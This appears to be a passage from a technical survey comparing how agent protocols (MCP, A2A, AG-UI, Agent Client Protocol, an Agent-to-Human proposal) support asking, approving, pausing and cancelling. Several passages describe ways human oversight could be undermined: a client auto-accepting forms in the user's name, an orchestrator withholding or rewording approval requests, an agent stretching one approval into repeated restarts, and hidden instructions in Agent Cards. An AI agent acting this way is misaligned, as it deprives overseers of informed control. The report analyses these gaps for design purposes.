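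A lost reply can also cause a call to be repeated. Suppose the manager accepts and the server does the work, but the connection fails before the result arrives. The client can't determine whether the work was done, so it may send the call again. Deleting the same 205 records twice does no further harm, but if the tool also refunds store credit, customers could get two refunds.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. According to TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, the US National Security Agency warned in May 2026 guidance that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency.

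The Model Context Protocol recommends tying the saved state to one user, one request and a short period. This stops another person from using the manager's approval, and stops anyone from using it for a different call. It doesn't stop the same client from sending the approval twice within the time limit, so the specification requires servers to enforce single use themselves where it matters.

A server could do so by numbering each approval and recording which ones it has used. But every copy of the server would need access to that record, and the new design was supposed to remove the need for shared storage. Developers who move to the simpler design could easily overlook this.

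The time limit can also inconvenience the person. The client must not read the saved state, and an elicitation has no standard field for a deadline, so a manager who answers after lunch may find that her approval has expired without warning.

### When a server may ask

Since July 2026, a server may ask the user a question only while handling a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, every question can now be traced to something the user or her agent started.

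A question may seem unprompted to the user even when one of the agent's calls led to it. An agent can make hundreds of calls while she is doing something else, and she may not know about that one. The host could help by showing the question beside the step that prompted it.

The rule also prevents a server from raising a new question later. Suppose a routine check that night shows that the last backup failed, so the deleted records can't be restored. The server can't ask the manager what to do until the client sends it another request, whereas a human colleague who had accepted the Basic Compact would phone her.

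Elicitation also doesn't cover the agent's own questions. If a request doesn't specify whether "inactive" means no orders or no logins, the model can write a question in the conversation, which the harness displays. Elicitation therefore does little about agents that start work without clarifying a vague request. It helps when a tool's developer knew in advance that a person would need to decide something.

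### Questions during long work

Some calls take longer than a connection can stay open. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for them, whose intended uses include human approval. Tasks began as an experimental feature in November 2025 and became an official extension in July 2026. Both the client and the server must support it, and the server decides when to use it.

Suppose the manager's agent calls a tool that merges duplicate customers across 200,000 records. The server returns a task identifier at once, and the client periodically checks the task's status. If the host crashes, it can use the identifier to resume checking. A task is in one of five states: working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. The Agent2Agent protocol has similar task states.

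A task can count as "completed" even if the merging tool ran and returned an error, because the extension's specification, also titled *Tasks*, uses "failed" only for errors in the protocol's own messages. A host that put a green tick beside every completed task would therefore mark some failed merges as successes.

When the task needs an answer, its status changes to `input_required` and the client sends the response in a `tasks/update` message. The client doesn't resend the original call, so asking a question doesn't restart the work. Each question has a label that the server can't reuse during the task, and the server should ignore a second answer to the same question. This makes tasks a better choice than a retry when the server has already done something before asking.

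The extension is much weaker at letting the person send input unprompted. A `tasks/update` message can contain only answers to the server's open questions. If the manager sees that the merge is keeping each customer's oldest address, she can't use this message to send a new rule. She has to wait for a relevant question or try to cancel the task.

### Progress and cancellation

In the Model Context Protocol, a server can send progress notifications during an ordinary call. A client may restart its timeout clock when one arrives, because the notification is a sign that work is happening, though not necessarily that the work is going well.

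Tasks don't support progress notifications. Each task has a status, creation and last-update times, and an optional message such as "6,000 of 200,000 records merged". The message doesn't have to describe what the server will do next.

How a client cancels an ordinary call depends on the connection. If the server runs on the same computer and exchanges messages directly with the client, the client sends the call's number and, optionally, a reason. If the server is on the web, the client closes the response stream without sending a reason. The server should then stop the work, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or can't be stopped.

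A cancellation can also arrive too late. If the manager presses Stop just after the deletion finishes, the server may already have sent a reply listing the 205 deleted records. The specification recommends that the client ignore replies to a cancelled call, so she may never see the list and could reasonably conclude that she stopped the deletion in time.

Cancelling a task gives her even less assurance. The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the task, which may still end as completed. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, without checking whether the task stopped. A well-designed host would display "cancellation requested" and keep checking until the task ends.

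### Can a person change the agent's goal?

None of these messages is designed to let a person revise the agent's goal. She can answer or refuse a question from the server, or request cancellation, which is her only option when the server hasn't asked her anything.

This is partly because, in MCP, the goal is in the conversation between the person and the model, while the server receives a tool's name and inputs. To change the goal, the manager types a message to the agent, which can then call a tool with different inputs. In the redirection benchmarks, models often handled such messages poorly.

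Leaving redirection to the host causes few problems when tools finish in seconds. It causes more when a tool itself runs an agent for an hour, because the person can redirect the agent that called the tool, but that agent has no standard way to pass the change on to work already under way. A server's developer could add a box for further instructions to each question the server asks, but the person could use it only when the server asked one.

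Elicitation helps a person and an agent establish common ground on the points a developer anticipated. It also lets the person veto at those points, which is a limited form of directability. Task states add a little observability.

### Can a client answer without showing the question?

The specification doesn't prescribe an interface and only recommends that clients have "user approval controls". The Model Context Protocol also allows a client to gather answers "from the user or other sources", and the overview of tasks suggests presenting requests "to the user or model". Taken alone, the last two phrases could seem to let a model answer for the person.

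Other passages count against that reading. A client must identify the server making the request, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review and change a form's answers before sending them. "Accept" means the user explicitly approved. The tasks specification applies the same rules to questions asked during a task. The looser phrases are probably there because the same mechanism also carries other requests, including sampling, in which a server requests use of the client's model. The July 2026 revision discourages new uses of sampling but keeps elicitation.

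A client that silently accepted a form in the user's name would therefore violate the most natural reading of the rules, but the server couldn't tell, because it would receive the same message whether the manager had read the question or a program had filled in the form. Such a program would be easy to write. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, which documents the official Ruby software for MCP, a developer registers a function to handle questions, and the client then answers them and retries the call automatically. The function can display a form, but a developer could also write a function that always accepts.

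URL mode offers stronger evidence. The client must get the user's explicit consent before opening the page, and must open it so that neither the client nor the model can see what she types. If the server also requires her to sign in there, it no longer relies only on what the client reports. For a dangerous deletion, a developer might reasonably accept the extra effort for the user.

### Whether people will read the questions

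An elicitation includes a message explaining why the server needs an answer, but it has no standard field for how urgent the question is or whether the action can be undone. A host connected to several servers therefore has little basis for showing the most important questions first. Each server also times its questions separately, with no information about how many the person has already answered that day.

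Clients should fill in a form with any default answers the server suggests. In the example above, the default keeps customers with store credit, which is the safer choice. If the developer had chosen the opposite default, a manager who pressed Submit without reading would have deleted those customers. Few testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment blocked a dangerous command, so developers should expect some people to submit forms without reading them.

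A specification defines the messages programs can exchange. It doesn't show how often servers request input, whether they do so at a good moment, or whether people answer carefully. The available adoption figures don't show this either. The release announcement reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits, but these kits serve many purposes, and an application can use one without ever displaying a question.

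Lists of compatible applications are more relevant. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients* labels applications by feature, including elicitation and tasks, and its volunteer-maintained *client matrix* covers extensions such as tasks. An application that supports one of these features may not support the other. PyPI's *Index of all Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients and their capabilities* lists Alpic Playground as supporting elicitation but not tasks. A count based on such lists would need care, since Blues' *canimcp*, a rival list, describes the official table as coarse and hard to maintain. The count would also give an application with a handful of users the same weight as one with millions.

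## Human input in agent-to-agent and agent-to-user protocols

With the Model Context Protocol, a person's answer usually travels only from the application on her screen to a tool. If her agent delegates work to a second agent, perhaps one run by another company, the answer must also travel between the agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for this kind of delegation. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and its maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses the Model Context Protocol.

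### The states of an A2A task

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four kinds of object that A2A defines. An agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists its skills and how to reach it. Other agents send it messages. If the work will take some time, the agent opens a task, and whatever the task produces is an artifact. The agent that delegates work is the client and the agent that accepts it is the server, so an agent in the middle of a chain is both.

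A task has one of these states:

| Kind | State | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted | The agent has received the task but not started it |
| | Working | The agent is doing the task |
| Interrupted | Input required | The agent needs more information |
| | Authorization required | The agent needs a credential or an approval |
| Terminal | Completed | The task succeeded |
| | Failed | An error ended the task |
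| | Canceled | The client or the server called the task off |
| | Rejected | The agent refused the task |

A ninth state, "unspecified", is a placeholder that the data format needs.

An interrupted task can continue once the client supplies what is missing, but a task in a terminal state can't restart. According to *Life of a Task*, a client that wants changes to finished work has to start a new interaction, which can refer back to the old task. So if an agent lacks a permission and reports "failed" instead of "authorization required", the client can't grant the permission and let the same task continue.

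A2A gives the client no operation for pausing a task, so only the agent doing the work can interrupt it. A copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* on GitHub bars messages only to tasks that have ended, so a client can apparently send a correction such as "leave the payment service alone" while the agent is still working. The Model Context Protocol provides no way to send such a message to a task. Whether a correction has any effect depends on the agent that receives it, and agents in the redirection benchmarks often adapted badly to late changes.

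### One request, two agents and a person

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) follows a request through a chain of two agents. AGNTCY develops open-source identity software for agents, and it began at Cisco, according to a statement in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. In its example, the checkout page of a live service has become slow:

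1. **Delegation.** The on-call engineer asks an agent, the orchestrator, to find the cause and fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator opens task A.
2. **Discovery.** The orchestrator reads the Agent Card of a specialist in infrastructure problems and checks the card's digital signature.
3. **Second delegation.** It sends the specialist a message, and the specialist opens task B.
4. **Work.** The specialist reads logs and monitoring data, which it may do without asking. It finds that restarting the payments service would solve the problem.
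5. **Interruption.** A restart needs a person's approval, so the specialist changes task B to "authorization required" and adds a message naming the action.
6. **Passing it up.** The orchestrator can't approve the restart either. It changes task A to the same state and passes on the request.
7. **Decision.** The engineer sees the request and approves it.
8. **Return.** The specialist receives a credential for the restart and presents it to the tool server, which checks it and restarts the service.
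9. **Close.** Both tasks end as completed.

The engineer can judge the restart against the goal she set, and AGNTCY argues that a person needs both pieces of information to decide. A request directly from the specialist might not mention the slow checkout.

Ghumare advises sending the credential outside the conversation, over a channel that the specialist controls. If it went back through the messages, the way the request came, every agent in the chain could read it.

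The orchestrator has considerable influence over step 6. A client that receives such a request can answer it, negotiate, refuse or pass it up, so some requests may never reach a person. The orchestrator may also reword the ones that do. If the specialist writes "restart payments in production" and the orchestrator passes on "apply the recommended fix", the engineer approves the fix without being told that it will restart payments in production.

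The specialist has a similar difficulty with messages from the orchestrator. A2A labels each message with its sender's role, but Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "user" as the role for any message from client to server, and the client here is the orchestrator. A "user" message that reads "approved" therefore doesn't show that a person approved anything.

Parts of this chain do not work yet. AGNTCY lists three missing pieces: a way for the orchestrator to declare in step 3 which operation it is requesting, a link between AGNTCY's own approval rules and A2A's interrupted state, and a standard format for the permission issued in step 7.

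### What the engineer has approved

Of these, the missing format is the most serious for the person. AGNTCY quotes a passage from the working draft of A2A's specification, which is newer than the 1.0.0 release. The passage leaves the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol to define the scope of a permission, how long it lasts and how someone withdraws it.

Suppose the restart doesn't help and the specialist wants to try again ten minutes later. The engineer may think she approved one restart, while the specialist's developer may have treated her answer as permission to keep restarting the service until the problem is solved. Under the draft, entering the "authorization required" state doesn't authorise anything by itself, and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained there covers later messages in the same task. But the developer, issuer or extension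 can specify that the credential does cover them, and A2A doesn't require anyone to tell the engineer.

Withdrawing the permission is harder. Suppose that just after approving, she learns that a large batch of refunds is running. She can ask the orchestrator to cancel task A, but A2A's cancel operation may not succeed, and it applies to only one task, so the orchestrator then has to cancel task B separately. Even if it does so in time, A2A doesn't invalidate a credential when its task ends. BIAN's *Integration Guide* describes an add-on called AGP, in which cancelling a delegation invalidates its token and immediately cancels everything delegated further down.

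AGNTCY proposes a short-lived permission tied to one action, one service, one agent and one task. It has published an example, but its software doesn't issue such permissions today. With this format, a server could check that a request is to restart the payments service, but it couldn't check the request against the engineer's condition that the fix be safe, because that condition exists only as ordinary prose.

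The same problem arises when one agent hands work to another. A call in the Model Context Protocol names the tool, so software can check the name against a list of allowed tools. An A2A request has no field for the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY's remedy is an optional declaration, such as "restart, payments service only", that the receiving agent could check when the request arrives. The declaration could only narrow what the sending agent was already allowed to do, because otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it.

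AGNTCY has a stake in the problem because it promotes its own software as part of the answer, but the gap is clear from the draft's wording. The A2A project is also working on the problem. In May 2026 it created a repository for an experimental authorization extension, a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026).

Some of the gap may be due to the state's history. The state already existed in version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, although AGNTCY presents authorization requests as new in version 1.0. In version 0.2.1, it meant the agent needed additional credentials, for instance to sign in to another system on the user's behalf. Signing in has established rules for scope and expiry, but version 1.0 uses the same state to request a person's judgement about an action, which has no such rules.

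### Opaque execution

A2A is built on opaque execution, which means agents cooperate based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

One reason for this is that a company can offer a specialist agent without revealing its methods or its other customers' data. Another is that the orchestrator's owner can replace one specialist with another, because the orchestrator relies on task states and messages rather than on how a particular model works. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) add a historical reason in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*. Earlier languages for software agents defined a message by what its sender believed and intended, which nobody outside the sender could verify, whereas both sides can observe a task state.

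Sharing more text would also have drawbacks. Written reasoning often leaves out what influenced a model, as the hint experiments showed. Text from another company's agent also goes into the client's context window and could contain hidden instructions. Ghumare reports that Palo Alto Networks found this risk in Agent Cards, whose descriptions and examples end up in the client's prompt.

A2A guarantees the engineer little more than the word "working", which answers few of Dekker and Woods's questions for supervisors. The specialist can attach a message to each change of state, but the protocol doesn't require the message to include a plan or a reason. Even the word "working" may not reach her promptly because, according to Ghumare, the call that starts a task doesn't return by default until the task ends or is interrupted. The GitHub copy of the specification requires an immediate reply instead,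 so developers need to check which behaviour their software follows. Clients can also poll for updates or, if the server supports it, receive them as they happen.

The lack of information matters most when she has to approve the restart. She would want to know whether any payments are in progress, what evidence points to this service, and whether a safer fix exists. The specialist may have all of this in its context window. If it sends only the name of the action, she has to approve or reject the command without that information, and with an extra agent between her and the work.

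It is also hard to work out afterwards what happened. Predoaia and colleagues found that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol has built-in tracing or an identifier that links all the tasks in a collaboration. They used outside software instead. They could do this because they had built every agent themselves, but a customer can't install tracing inside another company's agent.

Opaque execution still allows an agent to share its plans. The specialist could report what it is about to change, what it has checked and how to undo the change without revealing its model, prompts or tools. Most of the harm to observability therefore comes from A2A not requiring a minimum level of such reporting. An extension or a contract between the companies could set that minimum.

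### From the agent to the screen

A2A carries the request as far as the orchestrator, and two open protocols cover the last step of showing it to the engineer. CopilotKit, which makes tools for building agent interfaces, released AG-UI in May 2025, and the makers of the Zed code editor released the Agent Client Protocol that August. Both were changing quickly, so current versions may differ in detail from the 2025 designs described here.

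AG-UI sends an application a stream of small events as the agent works. The events mark the start and end of each run and step, and carry the agent's text and tool calls. The agent and the application can also share data, such as a draft or a task list. The agent sends a full copy first and then only the changes, and the user's edits can go back to the agent with the next run.

In AG-UI, the agent asks the user for a decision by calling a tool that belongs to the application. The tool might display "Restart payments?" with two buttons, and the user's choice returns as the tool's result. A developer can design whatever form the decision needs, but AG-UI doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask before a dangerous action, because the developer has to provide the tool and the model has to call it.

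The Agent Client Protocol connects a coding agent to an editor. It has a message for plans that gives each entry a priority and marks it as pending, in progress or completed. The agent must send the whole list with every update, and the editor replaces the old one. This partly solves the problem of stale plans, although an agent can still abandon a plan without updating it. Tool calls can include the files they affect and the proposed edits, so the editor can show the user where the agent is working.

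The agent may request permission before a tool call. Its options can include allowing or rejecting the action once or always. The editor may answer automatically according to the user's settings. Choosing "always" has the same weakness as an A2A approval, because the protocol doesn't define which later actions count as the same action.

The user can cancel the agent's current turn at any time. The agent should then stop its model and tools as soon as possible, and it must report the turn as cancelled. The editor should mark unfinished tool calls as cancelled as soon as it sends the cancellation request, so the screen may briefly show a command as stopped while it is still running.

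Agent-to-user protocols can show much more than A2A requires, partly because the agent and the interface usually serve the same person. But the orchestrator can't display what the specialist never sent. Even a simple approval may change form along the way. AGNTCY notes that the same decision could appear as "input required" in the Model Context Protocol and "authorization required" in A2A, and somebody has to make sure that both labels still refer to the same decision when it reaches the engineer's screen.

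### The Agent-to-Human proposal

In all of these designs, the request goes to whoever started the work. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that lets an agent look for the right person. Each person has a Human Card that lists their address, role, areas of expertise, contact methods and availability. For example, an agent that needs help with a server searches the cards for someone who knows servers and is available.

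An agent contacts a person in three situations: its confidence in the next action falls below a threshold, the action is one that the system's designers have marked as irreversible, or it is going in circles or has used up its allowed steps. The request states the reason, what has happened so far and what the person needs to do. There are four types of message:

| Type | Purpose | What the agent does meanwhile | Reply |
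|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Authorise a risky action | Stops at once | Allow or deny |
| Clarification | Choose between several valid courses | Pauses the current line of work | One of the options |
| Solicitation | Supply missing information | Waits for that information | Text, a file or data |
| Notification | Report progress or completion | Continues | None needed |

Software then turns the message into buttons in a chat application or a formatted email, and turns the reply back into data for the agent. When a reply will take longer, the agent can save its state and shut down until it arrives.

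The types are useful because a person can see from them what kind of answer is needed and whether work has stopped. The Model Context Protocol has no standard way for an elicitation to show whether work has stopped. Labels that distinguish blocked tasks from progress reports also help people decide what to look at first.

Liang and colleagues have not meaningfully evaluated the proposal. They describe one simulated case in which an agent running GPT-4 repairs a service with a memory leak. The agent finds Bob, an engineer, through his card, asks him which of two configuration files to change, and later gets his approval for a restart. A table contrasts this with an ordinary chat agent that guesses or gets stuck, but they report no measurements or tests with real users. They claim the case confirms that the protocol works, but it only illustrates how the messages fit together.

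Several parts of the design look doubtful. The confidence threshold, 0.8 in the example, has the same flaw as İnan and colleagues' uncertainty threshold, because a mistaken agent may be confident. Searching by expertise may find someone who understands servers but knows nothing about the sale that starts at noon, so the agent loses the common ground it had with the person who set the goal. The paper gives API keys as an example of what an agent might solicit, and replies go into the context window, so the keys would end up there too. The Model Context Protocol's rules for forms avoid this risk. The design also has no rule for what happens when nobody answers.

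The agent initiates all four types of message. The authors want people to be full participants in the system, but a person can't use any of these messages to redirect the agent without being prompted first. Notifications also don't require acknowledgement, so the agent has no evidence that the person saw or understood them.

### An analysis of what five protocols leave out

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether existing protocols could support groups of agents that make decisions together under an organisation's rules. They drew up six requirements from organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and regulations and standards for companies:

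- rules for who belongs to the group;
- structured debate;
- voting;
- keeping a record of minority views;
- passing decisions to a person;
- a log that nobody can secretly alter and from which others can reconstruct the decision.

They then read the specifications as they stood in June 2026 and gave each protocol two points for each requirement it supported, one for partial support and none for no support. They counted only what a specification defines, not what developers could build on top of it.

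| Protocol | Main purpose | Partly supported | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Access to tools | Log | 1 |
| A2A | Delegation | Membership | 1 |
| IBM's Agent Communication Protocol | Exchanging messages | Membership, debate | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Trust between agents, recorded on a blockchain | Membership, log | 2 |

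None of the five protocols fully met any requirement, and all five lacked support for voting, minority views and passing decisions to a person. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance needs a new layer above the existing protocols, though they acknowledge that A2A's extensions could in principle provide one.

The finding on human involvement is the least convincing. The paper defines this requirement as both the conditions for involving a person and the means of doing so, and "partial" as meeting some of a requirement. A2A's "authorization required" state provides a means without conditions, which would seem to earn a "partial", but the paper marks the requirement as absent and never discusses the state. It does discuss elicitation, but dismisses it as a request for input rather than a way to hand over a group's decision. A reader could reasonably give both protocols another point.

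The paper also misdates A2A's donation to the Linux Foundation, which happened in 2025, not 2026. It treats IBM's protocol as a separate standard, although IBM had merged it into A2A in August 2025. (IBM's protocol is unrelated to the Agent Client Protocol, despite the shared initials.) The authors made the classifications themselves and don't report having anyone else repeat them.

The low scores also reflect the choice of requirements. None of the protocols was designed for agents that vote, and the engineer in AGNTCY's example doesn't need voting. But she needs a reliable record of what she approved, and the analysis is right that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol defines a complete one.

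### How the protocols compare

Richer protocols take more work to use. Predoaia and colleagues built a small system in which four agents together turned a written description into a software model, first with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and then with A2A. The A2A version needed 1,898 lines of code and the MCP version 1,255, and each delegation took six coordination steps with A2A and two with MCP. But A2A kept track of the state of each task, which developers had to program themselves with MCP.

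They also rated A2A as supporting requests for clarification and the Model Context Protocol as not supporting them. Their agents never asked for clarification, so these ratings come from reading the specifications. The Model Context Protocol's rating seems too harsh, because elicitation was already available in the protocol.

The table below covers what each protocol defines. A product may add more, and an agent may leave optional features unused.

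| | Model Context Protocol | A2A | AG-UI | Agent Client Protocol | Agent-to-Human proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Showing intentions** | Optional status text | Optional message with each state | Steps and tool calls as they happen | Plan with the status of each entry | Reason and context with each request |
| **Asking** | Elicitation by a tool server | Two interrupted states | A tool that the application displays | Permission request before a tool call | Permission, clarification and solicitation |
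| **Pausing** | While the server waits for an answer | While the agent waits for input or approval | While the agent waits for the application's tool | While the agent waits for permission | Depends on the type of message |
| **Redirecting** | None; the person can only answer questions | New message to an unfinished task, with no guaranteed effect | New message or edited shared data in the next run | New prompt, normally after the current turn ends | None that the person can start |
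| **Cancelling** | Possible, but the work may continue | Possible, but success isn't guaranteed | The application can abandon the run; tools may continue | The agent must end the turn and should stop its tools | None |
| **Recording what was agreed** | The answer goes to the server; no standard record | Task history, but the terms of a permission are undefined | Messages and shared data; no separate record of approvals | Conversation history; "always" has no defined scope | Reply names the person and the decision; no standard log |
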